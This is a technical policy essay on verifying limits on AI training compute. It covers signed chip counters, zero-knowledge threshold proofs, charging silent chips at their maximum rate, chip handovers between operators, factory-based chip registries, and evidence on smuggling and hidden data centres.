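The times for creating proofs are based on one participant in 64 changing their balance in each period, but in a compute fleet every chip would report in every period. Mohamed and Karame measured 369 updates per second, so 65,536 updates would take about three minutes. The operator can process each update as it arrives, which leaves little to do at the end of the period.

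### Requiring every chip to sign

An exchange has to let customers stay inactive, because a customer who makes no trades keeps the same balance. If a participant doesn't sign, the bitmask shows a 0 and the old value stays in V. A compute operator could exploit this. If Acme marks chip 3 with a 0, the chip's key drops out of the aggregate key, its counter stays at 60, and all five checks pass. The fleet's recorded use for the period falls from 45 to 30. The operator with 100,000 chips could hide its 20,000 the same way.

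The regulator must therefore require a bitmask of all 1s. An idle chip would sign an update of zero, as chip 1 does in the table, so the regulator can tell it apart from a chip that didn't report.

Requiring every chip to sign simplifies the system, because the aggregate key is then the sum of all the keys on the registry. The regulator can compute this key and use it in check 2, so the operator no longer has to prove anything about the bitmask. Under the original design, participants also have to confirm that the provider applied their updates, which Mohamed and Karame call unavoidable. When the bitmask must be all 1s, this confirmation is unnecessary, because dropping a chip's update also drops its signature.

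In the original, each customer checks that S contains their key. Chips have no owner who would do this, so the registrar should compute S itself and sign it. The registrar can use one pairing equation to test each chip's contribution to S against the public key on the registry.

The all-ones rule needs its own security proof. Mohamed and Karame proved that a provider can't change a participant's value without a signature. That is enough for an exchange, where an unsigned entry should stay as it is. But their definition of security allows a provider to mark a silent participant with a 1 if it leaves the value unchanged. Rogue or cancelling keys would make this possible, so the compute version would also need proofs of possession and certified keys.

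The rule that a chip signs only once per period matters even more here, because an operator with two updates from one chip could forge a signed update for any number. Suppose chip 3 signs an update of 15 and later one of 10. Subtracting the second signature from the first cancels the shared H(E) term and leaves the signed equivalent of 5 units. The operator can divide that by 5 to get one unit, then add it to or subtract it from either update as many times as it wants. Mohamed and Karame therefore allow one update per participant per period. A chip would have to enforce this limit in hardware, even after losing power halfway through signing.

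The counters also need more bits than bank balances. The prototype allows 64 bits per value, enough for numbers up to about 1.8×10^19. A chip can perform 7.8×10^21 operations in a quarter, and a ten-year total would need 79 bits. Counting in millions of operations would bring that total under 64 bits. The fleet's use for a quarter is the difference between two committed totals, and the operator gives a range proof that this difference is below the limit.

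### The burden on the chips

To build the proof for check 3, the operator needs helper values as well as public keys. Helper values are fixed public points that each chip has multiplied by its private key, and a chip has to supply about two for every place on the list. The method requires the number of places to be a power of two, so a fleet of 100,000 chips needs a list with 131,072 places. Each chip would therefore have to produce about 262,000 helper values, or 8.4 megabytes. This would take a server core nearly a minute, based on extrapolation from the 28 seconds that Mohamed and Karame measured. The work involves the private key, so it has to happen inside the chip's security processor. If that processor were a hundred times slower than a server core, registration would take about an hour and a half per chip.

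Splitting the fleet into groups reduces this burden. Mohamed and Karame suggest doing this for exchanges with hundreds of millions of customers, and it would suit chips even better. In groups of 1,024, each chip would produce about 2,000 helper values, which would take a server core less than half a second. The regulator would then check 98 proofs, which would take at most seven seconds at 70 milliseconds each, and add up the 98 committed totals.

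The signature scheme is harder to accommodate. A chip that signs with ECDSA can't take part, and neither can one with standard BLS firmware, because the signed update has a second term that ordinary BLS signatures lack. Manufacturers would have to add the scheme before shipping the chips or through a firmware update. The system also needs a setup ceremony to create the public points and destroy τ. Garg and colleagues call such ceremonies well known and widely used. Several governments could contribute to one, and τ would stay secret as long as at least one destroyed its share.

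### Comparison with checking ordinary signatures

Schemes of this kind became popular partly because proving ordinary signatures in zero knowledge used to be slow. Garg and colleagues reported in 2024 that general-purpose provers took hours and hundreds of gigabytes of memory to combine a few thousand signed votes. They expected modest numbers of signers to take a few minutes, even with a signature and a hash function chosen for speed. Their own scheme, which also relies on published helper values, combined 1,000 signatures in under half a second.

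Provers have since become much faster, so a laptop could produce the full-pass proof in minutes. The table compares that proof with the two alternatives for a fleet of that size, using estimates based on the published figures.

| | Full pass | BLS signatures on commitments | Permissioned vector commitment, groups of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplies at registration | Public key | Public key | Public key and about 2,000 helper values |
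| Chip supplies each quarter | Reading and signature | Reading, commitment and signature | Signed update |
| Operator's work | Under 3 minutes | Adding signatures, one range proof | About 4.5 minutes |
| Regulator receives | One proof | 100,000 commitments | 98 short proofs |
| Regulator's checking time | Milliseconds to seconds | Just over 2 minutes | At most 7 seconds |

For a quarterly report, the full pass requires the least from the chips. It works with any signature scheme that a circuit can check, although some would take hours instead of minutes. It can also use signatures that resist quantum computers, whereas BLS and the permissioned vector commitment both depend on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. This matters because a registry may have to rely on keys that manufacturers built into chips many years earlier.

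Signing commitments is the simplest option to build if the regulator already holds all the keys. The permissioned vector commitment would be more attractive if the regulator wanted hourly rather than quarterly reports, because the operator could spread the work across the hour and the regulator could check the result in seconds.

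## Chips that are silent, idle, moved or replaced

The full pass and both schemes for merging signatures assume that every registered chip can sign when the quarter ends. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, some will be broken. A registered chip is silent if no valid reading from it arrived for the period. If the regulator rejected every claim with a silent chip, honest operators would almost never pass. Even if each chip independently had only a one in 100,000 chance of being silent, the probability that all of them report would be 0.99999^100,000, or about 37 percent, and real chips are much less reliable than that.

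### How many chips would be silent

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate of an H100 at about one per 50,000 hours. For 100,000 chips, that means a failure every half hour, or 4,320 in a 90-day quarter. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026), reports a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, or 7,200 a quarter. But a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had only 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 2,600 interruptions a quarter at that rate.

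These figures count interruptions to training, many of which leave every chip able to sign. In the smaller Meta job, faults that engineers traced to the GPU or its memory caused about 32 percent of interruptions, while software bugs, failed drives and network cables caused others. Restarting on the same hardware is often enough. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites one study in which this fixed 22.7 percent of failures and another in which it fixed 73 percent.

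The threshold claim depends on how many chips can't sign at the end of the quarter. On average, the number offline equals failures per day, times the days each repair takes, times the chips each failure takes offline. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, assume that hardware repairs take three or five days, and say this may be too short for parts in high demand. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, describe how Google repairs its machines. A single faulty component puts a whole machine out of service, along with perhaps eight GPUs, and technicians then alternate between repairs and hours of testing until the machine passes.

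The table below applies this calculation to two failure rates, counting 78 percent of failures as hardware faults. The lower rate comes from the training of Meta's Llama 3, when 16,384 GPUs had 419 failures in 54 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The middle row uses a direct measurement instead. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that the average GPU machine in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, was available 99.5 percent of the time.

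| Basis for the estimate | Chips offline at once, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 rate, one chip per failure, repairs of 3 to 5 days | 110 to 185 |
| Delta's availability | 500 |
| Meta's 18-minute rate, eight chips per failure, repairs of 3 to 5 days | 1,500 to 2,500 |

Most of these chips will work again after a repair and can then sign for the quarter that has just ended, so a deadline two or three weeks into the next quarter would leave far fewer silent chips. Others will never work again. If every fault in a GPU or its memory destroyed the chip, the fleet would lose between 800 and 2,300 chips a quarter. That range is probably too high, because some memory faults clear after a restart.

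Maintenance also greatly affects how often hardware fails. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent in a cluster of thousands of GPUs. A regulator would struggle to set a single normal number of silent chips for all operators.

### A signed zero

Large fleets also contain working chips that sit idle. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's H100s, which were still new, averaged 20 percent utilisation, and that some never received a job. Salpekar and colleagues keep a few GPUs on standby to replace failed ones.

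Idle chips should sign a zero, as they would under the permissioned vector commitment. If the counter keeps its value without power, even a spare chip in a storeroom can sign a zero once somebody plugs it in. A missing reading is ambiguous, because the chip could be broken, a cable could be loose, or the operator could be hiding something.

Gaps in the data are common even when chips work. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs in which some measurements disappeared for days. It filled the gaps by drawing a straight line between the values on either side, which is reasonable for predicting failures. But if a regulator estimated compute this way from samples of a chip's speed, operators would have an incentive to cut the feed on their busiest days. A running total avoids this problem as long as another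 reading eventually arrives, because that reading includes all the work done during the gap.

### Excuses

The regulator could leave a silent chip out of the total if the operator explains what happened to it. But if nobody checks the explanations, the original problem returns, because the operator can claim that any chip it wants to hide is broken.

In the uneven version of the 100,000-chip example, the operator had to hide only 4,001 of its 5,000 busy chips, or 4 percent of the fleet. That many failures would not look suspicious. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 percent per month, so 4 percent in a quarter would seem lower than average.

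A true excuse can still leave a lot of computation out of the total. Suppose one of the busy chips, which would have performed 5×10^21 operations over the quarter, dies after 79 days. It has already performed about 4.4×10^21 operations, all of which would be left out if the chip were excused for the whole quarter. An operator could also destroy the chips after finishing a training run. Destroying 4,001 H100s would cost about $120 million at the $30,000 per chip that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses in a cost estimate, and a government might be willing to pay that. An excuse should therefore cover only the time after the chip stopped working, and the regulator needs physical evidence that the chip is off or destroyed.

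### Charging silent chips at their maximum

The regulator can avoid judging excuses by assuming that every silent chip ran at full speed all quarter. No published threshold proof appears to include this rule, but it needs only a small change to the full pass. Write cᵢ for the most that chip i could have done in the period, which is its maximum rate on the registry multiplied by the length of the period. The proof then gives each chip a charge uᵢ:

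- uᵢ = xᵢ if the operator has a valid signed reading xᵢ
- uᵢ = cᵢ if it doesn't

The operator proves that the charges add up to less than L. Since no chip can exceed its maximum, the charge is never lower than the chip's real use, and so

Σ (real use) ≤ Σ uᵢ < L.

The conclusion holds no matter why a chip is silent. For each chip, the operator gives the circuit a private bit that marks the chip as silent or not, so the regulator doesn't learn which chips were silent. Merging signatures gives less privacy, because the operator would have to name the silent chips so that the regulator could take their keys out of the check and add their charges to the total.

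At the peak of 10^15 operations per second used earlier, the charge for a silent chip is 7.776×10^21 a quarter. If the operator from the first example omits 20,000 of its equally busy chips, the proof now gives

80,000 × 1.2×10^21 + 20,000 × 7.776×10^21 ≈ 2.5×10^26,

which is more than twice what the fleet really did. Leaving out a chip can only raise the total, so the operator has a reason to get a reading from every chip it can.

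Now take an honest operator whose chips average 9×10^20 operations, for a total of 9×10^25. Each silent chip adds 7.776×10^21 to the total instead of 9×10^20, an increase of 6.876×10^21. The operator has 10^25 to spare, and 10^25 ÷ 6.876×10^21 ≈ 1,454.3, so it can pass with up to 1,454 silent chips. The number falls quickly as the fleet approaches the limit:

| Average use per reporting chip | Fleet total if all report | Silent chips allowed |
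|---|---|---|
| 5×10^20 | 5×10^25 | 6,871 |
| 8×10^20 | 8×10^25 | 2,866 |
| 9×10^20 | 9×10^25 | 1,454 |
| 9.5×10^20 | 9.5×10^25 | 732 |
| 9.9×10^20 | 9.9×10^25 | 147 |

An operator that expects 500 silent chips has to keep its average below about 9.7×10^20, which means giving up 3 or 4 percent of its allowance. With 2,500 silent chips, the limit on the average drops to 8.3×10^20, and the operator gives up about 17 percent. This burden falls on operators with unreliable hardware, slow repairs or little room under the limit. They could reduce it by buying chips whose signing circuit has its own power and memory, so that a broken accelerator can often still report.

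Counting silent chips at a lower rate would be more lenient, but operators could again lower their recorded totals by silencing chips. If the regulator counted each silent chip at the average of the reporting chips, the operator in the uneven example could silence its 5,000 busy chips and cut its recorded total from 1.2×10^26 to 10^26. If the regulator used each chip's reading from the previous quarter, an operator could lower its total by leaving chips idle one quarter and running them silently the next.

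The registry must also list each chip's true maximum rate. If an operator can run a chip faster than its rated speed, or use a number format in which it performs more operations per second, the compute attributed to it may be too low. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a chip's designer might understate or overstate its performance, and suggests comparing new chips with known ones or scanning their circuits.

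The charge protects the claim about the total, but the regulator still doesn't know where the silent chips are. An operator using half its allowance could hand 6,871 chips to a secret project and still pass every quarter. The claim about its registered fleet would be true, but the secret project might combine those chips with unlisted ones. The regulator should ask for the number of silent chips and look for any that stay silent for two quarters in a row.

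### Charging only for unexplained time

The charging rule is a limited form of compute accounting, because unexplained capacity counts against the operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a formula for this that needs no trusted counters. The verifier uses power meters to count the hours each chip was active. It then divides the operator's declared operations by the chip's peak speed and by the highest plausible efficiency, which gives the number of hours the declared work accounts for.

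Suppose a chip was active for all 2,160 hours of the quarter and its operator declares 9×10^20 operations. At 50 percent efficiency, a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second performs 1.8×10^18 operations an hour, so the declared work accounts for 500 hours. The other 1,660 hours count against the operator, even if the chip spent them waiting for data. With a trusted counter, those idle hours would not count. If the chip is silent, none of the 2,160 hours are accounted for, and its full peak output for the quarter, 7.776×10^21 operations, counts against the operator.

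This comparison suggests that assuming maximum use only since a chip's last reading would be easier on honest operators. Each chip would sign its running total and the date every day. If it then fell silent, the proof would take the last signed total and add 8.64×10^19 operations, the most the chip could do in a day, for every day afterwards. A chip that died halfway through the quarter would have half the quarter's maximum added. If such failures were spread evenly over the quarter, the operator averaging 9×10^20 could tolerate about 2,900 dead chips instead of 1,454. If an inspector confirmed within five days that a chip was dead, the proof would add at most 4.3×10^20 operations.

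Dated readings also relax the earlier rule that a chip may sign only one reading per quarter. If an operator submitted a February reading in place of a March one, the days in between would be counted at the chip's maximum use, which is never less than its real use. The permissioned vector commitment would still need a limit of one reading per period to prevent forged updates, so each day would have to be a separate period.

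Limiting how long a silent chip can run also limits the charge. *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's series on hardware guarantees (2025) describes firmware that needs regular authorisation to keep a chip working, with renewal depending on the evidence that auditors have received. If each licence lasted seven days and required a fresh reading, a chip could do at most 6×10^20 operations after its last report. That is less than the average chip does in the quarter, so an honest operator would be charged very little for a silent chip.

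The drawbacks are that somebody outside the company could shut down its fleet, and that the lock might fail. Petrie and Aarne note that a well-timed change in voltage can make some chips run unapproved firmware. If that happened, the regulator would count seven days of use for a chip that had run for ninety.

Sometimes the charges alone will push an operator over the limit. This doesn't prove that the operator broke the rule, because its silent chips may have done nothing. For ambiguous findings, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes gradually more severe responses, starting with a request for clarification, then focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. If a missing chip comes back from repair in May with its counter intact, the operator could also prove the first-quarter claim again with the real reading.

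### Opening and closing readings

A chip's use in a quarter is its closing reading minus its opening reading. If each closing reading is also the next quarter's opening reading, no operation can go uncounted between quarters.

Operators could still shift work from one quarter to the next by delaying the closing reading. If the whole fleet ran at its peak for a week after 31 March, it would perform 6×10^25 operations, which the operator could count towards whichever quarter had more room. Each chip should therefore save its total at midnight when the quarter ends, even if the operator collects the figure weeks later. This needs a trustworthy clock, which Petrie and Aarne list among the requirements for their hardware. A chip that is switched off at midnight can save its total when it next starts, because the total can't have changed while it was off.

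The counter must never return to zero unnoticed. A 64-bit counter of single operations would overflow after about five hours at full speed, which is another reason to count in larger units. A restart could also reset the counter. On Delta, some GPU errors require engineers to reboot the whole machine, and one such recovery took 23 hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping the count in storage that can only count upwards, for example by burning tiny fuses on the chip.

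If a fault erases the total anyway, the chip should record the reset permanently and include it in every later reading. Suppose a chip signs a reading on 10 February, loses its counter on 12 February and shows 2×10^20 operations on 31 March. The proof should add the chip's use up to 10 February, the maximum it could have performed in the two days before the reset (1.7×10^20) and the 2×10^20 since. Without the record of the reset, the operator could present 2×10^20 as the chip's use for the whole quarter.

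Chips added or removed during the quarter also need a reading when that happens. Acme's chip 4 was added on 1 March, so its opening reading dates from then and its maximum charge covers 31 days. A new chip's opening reading should be close to zero, since the factory will have run only a few tests. A higher figure suggests that somebody used the chip before registering it. A chip signs a final reading when it is retired. If it is too damaged to sign, charges continue until the regulator accepts evidence that it no longer works.

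A replacement chip has a new key and needs its own registry entry, even if it goes into the same slot. Technicians sometimes remove a healthy chip while looking for a fault and later install it elsewhere. The registry must therefore track each chip, not the machine it sits in.

### Moving a chip between operators

Suppose Acme sells chip 1 to another invented operator, Birch. Acme records that the chip left on 10 February, and Birch records that it arrived on 1 March. Neither operator's records cover the chip for the 18 days in between, when it could perform 1.6×10^21 operations at full speed. If 20,000 chips had the same gap, up to 3.1×10^25 operations could go unrecorded.

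Compute can also be overcounted. Chip 1 appears on both operators' lists for the quarter. If it signs a single reading for the whole quarter, both operators need that reading, and the same operations count twice. If Birch refuses to share the reading, Acme has to accept the maximum charge for a chip that worked normally.

Both problems disappear if the chip divides its history into numbered segments, each belonging to one operator. At the handover, the chip closes one segment and opens the next in a single step. It signs the operations performed in each segment along with the segment's number, operator, start and end. The registrar then adds one event to its log:

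| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Chip | pk₁ |
| From | Acme, segment 5 |
| To | Birch, segment 6 |
| Time | 10 February 2027, 12:00 |
| Signed by | Chip 1, Acme and Birch |

Each quarterly tree would now list segments instead of chips. Acme's tree contains segment 5 and Birch's contains segment 6. If the chip performed 4×10^20 operations before the handover and 5×10^20 after it, each operator reports its own part, and the two reports add up to the full 9×10^20. Birch doesn't learn how many operations the chip performed for Acme, because Birch's count starts at zero.

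The registrar can check that each chip's segments have no gaps or overlaps between them. The segment numbers also help it notice withheld readings. If a chip's latest reading is for segment 7 and nobody has submitted one for segment 6, the registrar knows that a reading is missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar safeguard for workload certificates, in which each chip keeps a secure count of the certificates it has issued.

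Birch is responsible for the chip from the handover onward, even while it is on a truck. If a delivery disappears, the missing chips' compute is counted toward Birch's total, which gives Birch a reason to report the loss quickly. A chip that goes back to its manufacturer for repair should change hands the same way, so that the manufacturer accounts for any tests it runs. If the chip is too badly damaged to sign the handover, Acme and the manufacturer can sign without it, and Acme's total then includes the most compute the chip could have done between its last reading and the handover.

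An operator could get around the limit by transferring chips to a company it owns. Acme could use 9×10^25 operations by the middle of February and then transfer its fleet to a subsidiary, which would start with a new allowance of 10^26. The handover record would show the transfer but wouldn't prevent it from resetting the allowance, so the law or treaty would have to apply one shared limit to companies under common ownership.

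## Where an independent list of chips would come from

The rules for silent, moved and replaced chips all start from a registry entry, so they don't cover a chip that never had one. Premise 1, that the registry lists every chip the operator uses, therefore needs other evidence.

### Why the proof cannot detect an unlisted chip

An operator that runs 80,000 chips, all registered, could make exactly the same proof if it also ran 20,000 unlisted chips in a different building. The registry root, the number of registered chips, the period and the limit would be the same in both cases. So would the private inputs, since an unlisted chip has no registry entry and the relation requires no reading from it. The regulator's software therefore has to give the same answer in both cases.

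This holds for any proof system because it depends only on what goes into the proof. Adding the condition "these are all my chips" to the relation wouldn't help, because a circuit can only check how its inputs relate to each other. The condition would be an unverified declaration by the operator. A signed declaration is still legally useful because the operator could face penalties if it were false.

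The relation could also require each registered chip to sign a list of the chips it exchanged data with. This would expose an unlisted chip working in the same cluster, but not a separate cluster that never communicates with a registered chip. To find the chips in that cluster, the regulator needs evidence from somebody who knew about them before the operator got them, or who came across them later.

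### Records that other people keep

Governance proposals mention most of the records below, but none appears to compare them as sources for a threshold proof.

| Record | What it reveals | Who could falsify it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging output | How many chips exist | The factory, or a government that controls it | Deliveries of memory and other parts |
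| Keys recorded at manufacture | Which public keys belong to real chips | The chip's manufacturer | The packaging plant's count |
| Sales and customs records | The first buyer and the declared destination | Sellers, buyers and shippers | Records from the other side of the sale or border |
| Mandatory registration | Who holds a chip now | The operator | Sales records |
| Resale and disposal reports | Where a chip went after its first sale | Buyer and seller together | The chip's own signature, or physical remains |

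Factory output gives the best total because few companies are involved. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step used for frontier accelerators. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these accelerators need.

A regulator can check one company's figures against another's. Suppose a packaging plant reports a million finished chips, each with six stacks of memory, but the memory makers delivered 6.3 million stacks. The extra 300,000 stacks are enough for another 50,000 chips. The extra stacks may be in a warehouse or attached to chips that failed testing, and the plant should be able to show where they are.

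The totals have to be accurate. At 10^15 operations per second each, about 12,900 chips can reach the limit of 10^26 operations in a quarter. In a production run of a million chips, an error of 1.3 percent is enough to hide that many. Scrapped chips need their own records too, because any that still work would otherwise be missing from the list.

A total gives the regulator the number of chips to look for, but the registry also needs each chip's public key. The manufacturer can record these keys before any operator has access to the chips. Because the manufacturer could leave some keys off its list, the regulator should compare the number of keys with the packaging plant's count. If different companies supply the two figures, they would have to collude to hide a batch. This gives some protection against a dishonest company, but less against a government that controls both companies.

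Sales records connect keys to owners, but a seller knows only its own customer. Customs records are also limited, since chips usually cross borders inside computers and a form may describe only the computer. Registration by operators can cover what happens to chips after the first sale, but it is the weakest source by itself because operators can leave out chips they want to hide.

### A directory that starts at the factory

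Shavit proposed in 2023 to build a "chip owner directory" from these records. A consortium of governments would monitor the production lines at every advanced chip factory, perhaps by filming key machines continuously, as inspectors do with nuclear fuel. Fewer than two dozen such factories existed at the time. Countries could detect a new one by tracking sales of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers.

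The consortium would then track the wafers as other plants cut them up and packaged them. If any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. This chain of custody would continue until the chip reached its final owner, whom the directory would list next to the chip's unique ID. Owners would have to report resales and damage, and if an owner lost many chips, the consortium could investigate whether the loss was real. Shavit would exempt individual buyers as long as they held only a small share of the chips.

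Most later proposals include something similar. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track chip production, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

For a threshold proof, the directory should list a chip from the day it is made, with the manufacturer as its first holder. Every key would then always have a status, and the registrar could check that the numbers add up. Here is an invented example for a million chips:

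| Status | Number of keys |
|---|---|
| Registered to an operator | 930,000 |
| In stock with the manufacturer or a distributor | 40,000 |
| In transit | 15,000 |
| Confirmed destroyed | 3,000 |
| No current record | 12,000 |

The last row shows 12,000 unlisted chips. At full speed, they could perform 9.3×10^25 operations in a quarter, almost the entire limit. No single operator's registry could reveal that they are missing, because the chips could belong to anyone. The registrar can find the shortfall only by adding up all the operators' lists and comparing the total with the manufacturer's.

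The registrar would also know who last held each of these keys and could apply the charging rule for silent chips to that holder until someone else registered the chip. Distributors would then have a strong reason to check their buyers.

### Law and practice in December 2026

The closest US measure to a registry law is the Chip Security Act, which is still a bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

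*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can detect illegal diversion. The department chooses the kind of mechanism, which can be hardware, firmware or software, or a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site.

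An inventory requirement could supply much of the information a registry needs, especially if the inventories recorded public keys. A location signal would supply less, because it shows where a chip is but doesn't have to identify its operator. The quoted requirement covers only chips that are exported or that change hands abroad. An American company running American chips in Texas would have nothing to report, so the Act could not support a threshold claim about most of the largest fleets.

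The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, wrote in March that the bill's chip-tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia said otherwise in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

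Nvidia announced a chip-tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will now require it for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. The tool uses data from the servers and message travel times, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

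The time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres from the server that sent the message. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's key to another machine.

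Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always from Singapore. Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement.

For a registry, accuracy matters less than how many chips take part. The tool covers about 100,000 GPUs, or roughly half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* counts worldwide. Like a coverage proof, a location check also misses chips that were never enrolled or never unboxed, because it finds only chips that run the software and respond.

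### What smuggling reveals about sales records

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged it. Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a complicated supply chain, in which the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". By that account, Nvidia's sales records stop at least two steps before the smuggler.

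The senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed but couldn't examine all of them. Huang testified that computers often stay in boxes at data centres for weeks or months and that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia has found no proof that the company smuggled chips, but it and the Justice Department are still investigating.

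A registry could narrow this gap by requiring buyers to switch on each chip and have it sign a random number within, say, 30 days of delivery. Missing chips would then be overdue after a month. The signature would show that somebody has the chip, but not who or where, so the regulator would still need site checks.

Court cases give some idea of how many chips are smuggled. *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China. At $30,000 per chip, that sum would buy at most about 83,000 chips, and fewer in practice because servers contain other expensive parts. Running at full speed, 83,000 chips could perform 6.5×10^26 operations in a quarter, more than six times the limit.

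Renting is a separate route around export controls. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), committee chairman Tim Scott refers to reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Commerce Department now requires a licence for large rentals of this kind, and *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia asks neoclouds who their customers are. Rentals are less of a problem for a limit on a fleet's total, because a registered chip in Malaysia counts towards its operator's total whoever uses it.

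### How many chips are untraced

The best public estimate of the gap comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose data *How to Catch a GPU* uses. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. It puts another 1.12 million in a category for China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies or unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

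The table converts chip counts into operations, assuming each chip performs like an H100. It gives the total at full speed and at the average use in the earlier 100,000-chip example.

| Chips | Operations per quarter at full speed | At the example fleet's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.8×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |
| 100,000 | 7.8×10^26 | 1.2×10^26 |
| 1 million | 7.8×10^27 | 1.2×10^27 |
| 4.5 million | 3.5×10^28 | 5.4×10^27 |

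A million untraceable chips could thus perform 78 times the 10^26 limit at full speed, or 12 times at the lower rate. They probably belong to many owners, most of whom have no reason to hide them, so this is an upper bound on the hidden capacity, and we can infer little from it about any particular operator. But an operator could cheat with far fewer chips. If its registered fleet has already performed 9×10^25 operations, about 1,300 unlisted chips (0.13% of a million) running at full speed would take it over the limit.

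Even the 15.7 million traced chips could not be entered in a registry yet, because tracing here means estimating how many chips a company has, and an estimate contains no public keys. The estimates could still expose a large omission. If Epoch AI's data suggested that a company owned 500,000 chips and its registry listed 300,000, the regulator would know to ask about the rest. An omission of 5,000 would fall within the margin of error.

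### Looking for the buildings

Regulators can also look for unlisted chips by searching for the data centres that house them. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that hold about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, although it searched only for large facilities.

Satellites can find a big data centre by its cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts but fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. A facility with 1,000 H100s, however, can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

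*How to Catch a GPU* therefore puts the limit of reliable detection at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. This figure is based on one piece of open research, an image classifier that found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which were 3.2 megawatts or less. The test therefore provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and operators may be able to hide larger ones by disguising their cooling. The paper concludes that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

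Electricity records have similar limits. A constant load of 10 megawatts is easy for a utility to see, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have constant loads too. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the US, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

One facility just below the detection limit, running at full speed, could not exceed 10^26 operations in a quarter, but two together could, and one could push a registered fleet's total over that number. An operator could also split 20,000 unlisted chips among twenty ordinary-looking buildings. That would slow down a large training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but would make little difference to answering users' queries. Methods for training over slow connections are also improving, so splitting up a cluster will probably slow training less in the future.

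### New chips and old ones

How well a registry could work depends mostly on when the chips were made. For new chips, *How to Catch a GPU* proposes to follow every chip from fabrication to installation, presume that transfers outside the monitored system are forbidden, and halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track. It argues that this plan is technically sufficient today because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build. It sets aside legal, commercial and political obstacles.

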